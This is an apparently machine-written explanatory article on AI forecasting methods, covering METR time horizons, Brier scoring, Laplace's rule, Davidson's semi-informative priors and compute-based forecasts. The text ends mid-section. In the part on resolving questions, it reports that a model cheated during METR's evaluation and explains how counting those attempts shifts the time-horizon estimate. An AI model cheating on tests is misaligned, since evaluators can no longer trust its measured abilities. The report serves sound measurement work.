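# How the pace of AI progress has changed AI forecasting: the methods used and how well they performed

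## What a technology forecast contains and how it is scored

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Its best-known product is the AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, describes how timelines shifted over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. The shift appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasting methods have also changed, because results kept arriving before forecasters expected them.

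The methods are easiest to see at work on a single question: when will AI complete a month-long software project?

### Three ways to start

One forecaster starts with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, used as a starting probability. As of early 2025, no AI system had completed a month-long project, so the base rate was zero no matter how many past years the forecaster included. Zero is a poor forecast for anything possible, and a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives a small positive probability for the next year after a run of years without the event. Both calculations assume that next year will resemble the earlier ones. They give 1965 and 2024 the same weight, although AI was far closer to completing such a project in 2024.

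Another forecaster looks for comparable past cases, called a reference class, and assumes that the new case belongs with them. She might look at how long AI took to master earlier demanding tests. When MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on it. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. From this she would expect AI to master month-long projects within about three years of the first good test of them. A colleague who uses the electrification of American factories would expect a much longer wait, since productivity gains there came two to four decades after first adoption. Electrification is arguably the wrong class, because it concerns how a technology spreads and the question concerns a first success, but the method doesn't rule it out. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre,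 suggests averaging three to five similar cases, which makes the choice of cases matter less but doesn't eliminate the problem.

The last forecaster uses trend extrapolation: she fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, supply the measurements. They worked mostly at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they estimated each system's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, stood at about 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. They count a working month as 167 hours, so the sum is short:

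167 × 60 ÷ 110 ≈ 91, which is about 6.5 doublings

6.5 × 207 days ≈ 1,350 days, or 3.7 years

This extrapolation gives a date around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' own extrapolation gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. This method assumes that growth continues at the same rate, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Counting years and comparing cases are both examples of what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. The inside view means forecasting from those details. Kahneman, who drew the distinction with Amos Tversky, describes the experience behind it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, the members privately estimated how much longer they needed. Their estimates, including the one from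 the team's curriculum expert, clustered around two years, but the book took eight more years. A few minutes after the team gave its estimates, Kahneman asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. Choosing a class is difficult for AI because there are no earlier human-level AIs to compare with, whereas Kahneman could ask about other textbook teams.

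Trend extrapolation falls between the inside and outside views. Like an outside view, it ignores how engineers will build the next system, but the forecaster still has to choose which curve to extend, and that requires a judgment about what drives progress. Kahneman's team was also extrapolating, from the couple of chapters it had already written. Many forecasters blend methods. In CeSIA's example, past cases give an estimate of three to four years between breakthroughs, a trend gives one and a half to two, and blending them gives two to three years with a wider margin of error.

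### What makes a forecast usable

A forecast that can turn out wrong needs a defined event, a date, a probability or an interval, and a resolution rule that states in advance how the question will be settled and from what source. "AI will soon handle big software projects" can never turn out wrong because it doesn't define "soon" or "big".

One example is *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The question is whether METR will estimate, during 2026, that some AI model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. It specifies the event, the year and the judge, and traders supplied the probability, which was 86% in one snapshot.

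A forecast of a quantity needs more than one number. Manifold's market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers the highest 50% horizon for any model released by the end of that month. At one point traders put 4% on less than 6 hours, 8% on 6 to 8 hours, 32% on 8 to 12, 36% on 12 to 16, 16% on 16 to 24 and 5% on anything longer (rounded). The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Here 44% of the probability is below 12 hours and 80% is below 16, so the median is between 12 and 16 hours, and a little under 13 if the 36% is spread evenly. Cutting off a tenth of the probability at each end leaves an 80% interval of roughly 7.5 to 21 hours. When each person in a group gives one number, the group's median is the middle answer.

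A single forecaster can report the same things. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a forecast for the end of 2026, made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster suspected that the trend had sped up and raised the median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 hours (the 20th percentile).

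"A month-long software project" is still too vague to score because it doesn't specify who would take a month or how reliably AI must succeed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so with a doubling every 207 days, requiring 80% success moves the forecast date roughly 14 to 18 months later.

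Two forecasters could accept all the measurements below and still give quite different dates, because they have different kinds of "project" in mind. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizon measures performance on test tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real, messier work. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a similar split, second-hand, from METR's November 2026 update. Recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but they fall short of people where the work calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

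Even when a question defines the event precisely, the answer can depend on how results are counted. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated in some of its attempts. If METR counts those attempts as failures, its usual practice, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. A question on whether any model had reached 167 hours would resolve "no" under the first two rules and "yes" under the third.

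Some questions never resolve. In *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?*, the user romeodean (2024) asked only for a count, but Metaculus, the forecasting site, annulled the question and its eight forecasters got no score. This risk may be growing for AI questions generally. In METR's account of its November results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

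### Scoring

The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. In the modern yes/no form, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains for beginners, the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, averaged over *N* questions:

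Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the squared gap for "it did not happen" to the squared gap for "it happened", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.) Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

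Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI will complete a month-long project by some date, another gives 25%, and it happens. The first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. The first score is much worse, but it is weak evidence about skill. An event with a true chance of 5% happens one time in twenty, and a forecaster who had estimated that chance correctly would then get the same score. Telling the two forecasters apart by skill takes many questions. The table shows what each would score by giving the same answer every time.

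| Outcome | Always 5% | Always 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One question, event happens | 0.9025 | 0.5625 |
| One question, event does not happen | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 20 questions, 1 event happens | 0.0475 | 0.0875 |
| 20 questions, 3 events happen | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| 20 questions, 5 events happen | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |

The questions also have to be independent. Suppose the 5% forecaster answers four questions, each about whether AI will pass a threshold on a different test, and AI passes all four. If the tests were independent, her forecasts implied a 1 in 160,000 chance of that, and she clearly misjudged. If a single advance in training raised all four scores together, she was surprised by one event with a 1 in 20 chance, and it was counted four times. A standard correction divides the number of questions *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes. With *ρ* at 0.7,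 four questions count as about 1.3 independent ones. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but AI results do tend to move together. Kwa and colleagues, for example, found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Good forecasts need calibration, but it is not enough. In Brier's worked example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones, and would have scored 0.42 on his scale. The forecasts in his example varied with the occasion and earned a better score of 0.19.

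The base rate therefore also serves as a baseline for judging forecasts. The Brier skill score is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes. For Brier's ten forecasts, it is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. NOAA, the American weather agency, warns in its training slides against comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of events, because part of the score reflects how variable the events were, not the forecaster's skill.

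### Benchmarks, AGI dates and questions nobody can score yet

Most AI questions that resolve depend on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. When the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer measures further progress. After GPT-4's result on MMLU, many leading models scored within a few points of each other, in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Anyone who extends a benchmark's trend will therefore reach the test's maximum score, even though AI may still be improving quickly.

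Scores can also mislead before a benchmark saturates. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that test questions had leaked into its training data. The time horizon was partly a response to saturation, since it puts very different systems on one scale, but it also has a ceiling. The 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

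The AI forecasts that draw the most attention give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most or all tasks, but these dates are often not comparable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. An older definition of HLMI requires only AI that carries out most human professions as well as a typical person. In early 2026, Metaculus forecasters put AGI at about 2033, but a forecasting site needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues judge those on Metaculus easier to meet than many common definitions. The 14-year gap between the Metaculus date and the survey's HLMI date therefore reflects both different opinions and different questions, in unknown proportions.

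Forecasters may also be predicting different stages. A system can exist inside a company well before businesses use it widely, and wide use can come well before economists see its effects in the statistics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

No one can score these AGI forecasts yet, because the event has not happened. Forecasters have track records on short-term, precise questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on those may not carry over to distant, vaguer ones. Long-range forecasts can still be partly checked, because they usually imply nearer predictions. For example, the trend that reaches a working month around the end of 2028 also implies three doublings from o3 by the end of 2026, to a little under 15 hours. A clear miss would count against the trend, but a hit would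 leave the following two years untested.

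## Base rates and reference classes, up to 2021

Until recently, AI forecasters had almost no nearer-term measurements against which to test a distant date. Alan Turing had no trend to extend in 1950, when he predicted how machines would do by 2000 in the conversation test now named after him. Neither did the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, the usual starting date for AI as a field. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes their expectations among the five well-known predictions it examines. Later forecasters could at least look at how such predictions had fared, how long other technologies had taken, and how many years had passed without success.

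### The collected predictions

The best-known attempt to learn from old predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range and the 50% year if it gave a probability. Some predictions were for AI a little below or well above human level, but he did not adjust their dates because there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

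The predicted dates often differ by half a century, but many fall about 20 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala count as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A cynical explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes the predictor's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong until after he retires. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI just before their own deaths. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate a life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

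They also concluded that experts predict no differently from anyone else. That finding rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data has no column for who is an expert. The 62 "expert" entries appear to be those labelled "expert authority", which meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore landed among the non-experts, and a journalist who deferred to researchers landed among the experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

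| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, then, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The clustering survives in every group except the last.

The meaning of the clustering is less clear. If each generation puts AI 20 years away, the predictions carry little information about AI. But Kurzweil first gave 2029 as his date for human-level AI in 1999 and still gave it in March 2024, according to *Timelines to Transformative AI*, Convergence Analysis' review of recent forecasts. *Timelines to Transformative AI* also warns against reading much into agreement between forecasters, since they may simply be copying one another.

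Forecast datasets also depend on whose predictions get recorded. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction, describes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* how it removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and summary results from large surveys before using the data. It wanted to keep surveys separate from public statements, and the two can differ. The few public predictions known from before 1980 were too early, but a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

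AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates the size of these biases. Optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and the project guesses that drawing predictors from this group moves the median date about two decades earlier. People are also more likely to publish a prediction if it is exciting and near, which accounts for less than another decade. The project found little sign that the Maes-Garreau law matters and only weak evidence of a preference for dates about 20 years ahead. Researchers also defined "human-level" differently. One took it to mean that a machine processes information on the same principles as a person, and another took it to mean doing about 80% of human jobs. The project concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

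These corrections are careful guesses that aren't based on scored forecasts. Applying any of them in 2015 would have moved the published dates later, but over the following decade most forecasters moved theirs earlier. That doesn't refute the corrections, since most of the dates are still ahead. It does show the limit of studying predictors, which can reveal that a group is optimistic but not how fast the technology is moving.

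### Why the method works for railways

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Experts tend to do well at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody gets to practise predicting the arrival of human-level AI. Railway planners have an advantage because they can learn from completed railways, but for a long time they didn't do so.

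Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Rail passenger numbers were about half the forecast. The errors neither scattered around zero nor shrank as the models improved, as they should have if bad data or crude models were to blame. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate underestimates by people who wanted their projects approved. In several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues reviewed, no planner had started from the record of similar projects.

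In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky recommended basing forecasts on how similar cases turned out. They argued that the habit of ignoring those results is perhaps the largest source of forecasting error. Flyvbjerg turned their advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their results, and places her own project in it. In practice, this pulls her best guess towards the class average and widens her margin of error. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) adds a last adjustment for whether the project looks riskier or safer than its class.

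Reference class forecasting was first used officially in 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. Planners had estimated that the line would cost £320 million. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that adjusting for past overruns raised the figure to £400 million, which left a 20% risk of overrun. A planner willing to accept more risk could have used the same distribution to set a lower budget. The UK transport department and the Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects that summer.

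Rail suits this method because there are many finished lines, and all of them can be compared by the percentage they went over budget. The errors are also stable: Flyvbjerg found no improvement in cost forecasts over 70 years, so a line built decades ago is still a fair guide to the next one.

AI lacks both the finished cases and the stability that reference class forecasting needs. The resources going into the field have grown so much that a project from 1970 is a poor guide to one from 2020. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent. Many people expect AGI to be such an outcome.

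### Counting failures

A forecaster with no completed cases to draw on can still count the years of failure and apply Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace devised the rule in the 18th century to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Suppose that AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving in any given year, and that nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging that over all possible values of *p* gives

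∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same sum, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *m* more years fail, given that *n* already have:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The Dartmouth meeting took place 70 years before 2026. With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%.

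The rule has a serious flaw: it starts out too optimistic. Applied in 1956, with no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, though hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success within the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. After decades of failure, trial length matters little, but the initial optimism still inflates the estimate.

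### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) tried to fix the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. The grant-making organisation wanted an AGI forecast that did not depend on anyone's interpretation of current AI systems. A prior is what a forecaster believes before looking at the evidence in question. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it draws on how hard other ambitious projects have been but ignores how AI systems perform.

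His main change is to replace Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his standard version the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within *m* further years becomes

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. Davidson's central value is *N* = 300, which implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years. After the same 70 years without AGI, this value gives a probability of 10/379, or about 2.6%, for AGI in the next ten years, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule.

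Another setting controls how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years then pass without success. In the standard version, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. Davidson considered settings that would cut it to 1/600 or leave it at 1/105, but rejected them as too strong and too weak a response, respectively, to 50 failures. The choice makes little difference if the first-trial probability is low, because a forecaster who expects a long wait learns little from the first few decades of failure.

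The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimated using reference classes. The last column below applies his formula at the end of 2020, after 64 failed years and with 16 to go.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, conservatively 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, at 1/300 4.2% |
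| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6.4% |

Davidson considers the top row the most relevant. It is based on 11 successful research efforts that took a median of 75 years, which would by itself suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76. He chooses a lower probability because the list omits failed efforts and because AGI may be harder than anything on it. The second row serves as a sanity check, since researchers in several fields are trying to develop transformative technologies, and a method that predicted many of them within a decade would be suspect. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant to AI. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak"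 and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting the count in 1956 gives 8.9%, and starting in 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.2%, but this counts a year of the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate rises to between 4% and 5%.

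He also questions whether a trial should be a year. If research produces breakthroughs, a better unit might be each 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done. Davidson estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so AI was accumulating trials unusually fast. On that basis, his central estimate for 2036 doubles from 4% to 8%. If progress depends on computation, a trial can be each 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation had fallen about 100-billion-fold since 1956, and Davidson expected another hundredfold drop by 2036. Spending was also rising, and he tried two guesses for the cost of the largest training run by that date, $100 million and $100 billion, arriving at a central estimate of 15%. The most aggressive combination of assumptions, with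 a high first-trial probability and a start in 2000, gives 28%.

For his overall estimate, he gave 30% weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He says he set the weights by intuition.

In the online discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's shorter announcement of the work, one commenter argued that Laplace's rule did not need the repair. If one rules out AGI before 2028, the unmodified rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, close to Davidson's headline figure. The commenter also suspected double counting. People call AGI "highly ambitious" because 65 years of work have not produced it, so choosing a low first-trial probability and then updating on those 65 years may count the same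 failure twice. Davidson answered that anyone in 1956 could have seen how ambitious the goal was, since it meant automating nearly all labour, though he allowed that hindsight might have made his range too low. He also pointed out that the agreement between the two figures was partly an accident, since his own estimate would fall to about 4% if he ruled out AGI until the end of 2028.

His better argument is that the high initial probability in Laplace's rule can, oddly, lead to a lower forecast later. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. Because the rule assigns such a high probability to early success, 64 years of failure leave her with little belief in it. By 2020 she is more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 2%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 50%,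 the same forecaster ends up with a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036.

A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, raised the more basic objection that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson defends the formula as a convenient way to spread belief over a very wide range of possible waiting times, which doesn't require anyone to believe in literal trials. He also found that models in which AGI requires several separate steps give similar answers after the first few decades.

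The framework leaves out research results, which is a bigger problem for AI forecasting. At the end of 2020, the version that counts years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, that chance falls to 2.6%, because six more years have failed and fewer remain. Because the formula only counts failed years, it gives the same figure however much AI systems improve in that time. Counting computation makes the forecast depend on the inputs to AI research, but still not on the results. Davidson intended this, and he warned that his figures were only a starting point, to be adjusted for the missing evidence. In 2021 he expected that evidence to lower the near-term odds, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI.

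### Choosing the class

Davidson's table already shows respectable classes giving different answers. The disagreement grows once the choice is open to anyone.

One possible reference class is "failed AI predictions". Armstrong and Sotala's set contains 15 predictions that had come due, all of them wrong. Laplace's rule then gives the next such prediction a 1/17 chance of being right, about 6%, whatever date it names. But the 15 failures are hardly independent, because they all follow from the single fact that human-level AI had not arrived. The class therefore adds little to counting the years without human-level AI.

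The reference class "transformative technologies" has perhaps two members, farming and industry. Two events in roughly 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which implies almost no chance of another by 2036. Davidson gets an upper limit of 1 in 130 on the annual probability from the same two events because he measures history by technological progress rather than years, and most of that progress is recent.

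The economist Robin Hanson treats much the same history as a series of changes in the rate of economic growth, which he thinks follow a timetable, with another one due. Armstrong and Sotala tested this kind of model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the industrial revolution depended on some religious or political accident, for example, its date was a matter of chance and the timetable means little. Hanson's model was inconsistent with many plausible views of history like this one. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held up better because it seemed to need only a market economy and no great catastrophe. Two or three past revolutions fit almost any pattern, so the same events can make a new one look remote or overdue, and the data cannot settle which.

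Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had earlier urged people to use the outside view more, came to think that the term was harmful. He listed what people meant by it in conversation, which included using reference classes, but also extending trends, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate to correct for bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Reference class forecasting had gained its reputation from its results in experiments and on projects such as railways, and people were trusting other methods that lacked such evidence because they shared its name. He proposed dropping the term and naming the actual method. He did not object to Davidson's reference classes, which are explicit and open to argument.

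Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, suggested a test in reply. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should say so. A tram line passes this test easily, but AGI probably fails it for every class above. Some critics therefore say that AGI has no good reference class and that forecasters should model what drives progress instead. This objection is weaker for smaller questions, such as how long a typical benchmark lasts before it is saturated, because by the mid-2020s there were enough saturated benchmarks to compare.

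Defenders of reference classes replied that all forecasting requires judgment. For example, someone predicting how late this year's Christmas presents will be has to decide how many past years to count. They doubted that reference classes were easier to manipulate than other tools, and they worried that people who stopped using them would rely on worse reasoning about details.

A more detailed model also has more inputs to choose. This is true of biological anchors, the model by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra that estimates AGI's computing needs by comparison with living brains. When Davidson included computation in his own model, he had to decide how many doublings of computation equal one doubling of accumulated research. With his central first-trial probability and the lower spending guess, one doubling gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, five give 7%, and ten give 4.4%. He chose five,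 based on how quickly image-recognition software had become more efficient, and noted that the true figure might be higher.

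## Forecasts built on computing power, 2020 to 2023

Davidson could base one version of his estimate on computation because its price had been falling for decades. Forecasters have good evidence that such trends can be extrapolated, and some idea of how far.

### Extending a technology trend

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling, the 1,024th aeroplane, which is ten doublings after the first, costs about a tenth as much as the first.

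*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies, fitting each rule to early data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, so its doublings come at regular intervals. Their forecasts diverge when production growth speeds up or slows down. If companies suddenly buy far more AI chips, Wright's law implies that prices will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate.

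Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning a steady trend plus random shocks that never wear off:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is log cost, *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock of typical size *K*. A forecaster who estimates *μ* from *m* past yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead makes a typical error of

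*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term under the square root comes from new shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and that mistake repeats every year. With seven years of data, the typical error is about 1.1*K* one year ahead, 4.9*K* ten years ahead and 12.6*K* thirty years ahead. If a typical shock changes the cost by a quarter, the thirty-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 17.

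Farmer and Lafond tested the method against the history of 53 technologies. Shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next, which made the actual errors larger than the simple formula implies. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors followed the pattern they expected. All 53 technologies had clearly improved, so the result is little help in predicting whether a new technology will improve.

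### Why computation became the yardstick

Cheaper computation doesn't guarantee more capable AI. The evidence linking the two became much stronger in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is their average error in predicting the next piece of text. When neither model size nor data held a model back, loss fell with training computation *C* along a smooth curve:

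loss ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Ten times as much computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The gain was small, but the pattern held across a more than ten-million-fold range of computation.

A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3. It had largely the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) instead of 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could do simple translation or arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks. The larger training run had apparently produced new abilities as well as a lower loss. The scaling law did not predict which abilities would appear, or when.

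In a 2022 explainer, Epoch AI gives further reasons for treating computation as the bottleneck. Researchers had proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades earlier, but these became competitive only with more computation. Training computation had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while image-recognition algorithms had become 44 times more efficient since 2012. Computation is also easy to count in arithmetic operations (FLOP), whereas ideas have no standard unit.

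Forecasters can still account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic improvements. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the operations counts as doubling effective compute.

### How much computation would be enough?

The idea of using the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need is older than deep learning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers' operations per second with the brain's and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

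Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable to train. TAI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with brain-like abilities using the algorithms of 2020, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

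Most of her estimates come from one formula, slightly simplified here:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thought the brain was somewhat better designed than the model would be. *D* is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how long each example must run before it shows whether a small change improved the model. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to master a new field.

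Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into three ranges, the middle one running from about 17 minutes to 12 days. With a midpoint of nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) and one training example per parameter as a round number, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³⁵ operations, which is close to her median for that range.

She used the formula for four of her six anchors. The medians below come from Epoch AI's explainer and the weights from Cotra's report.

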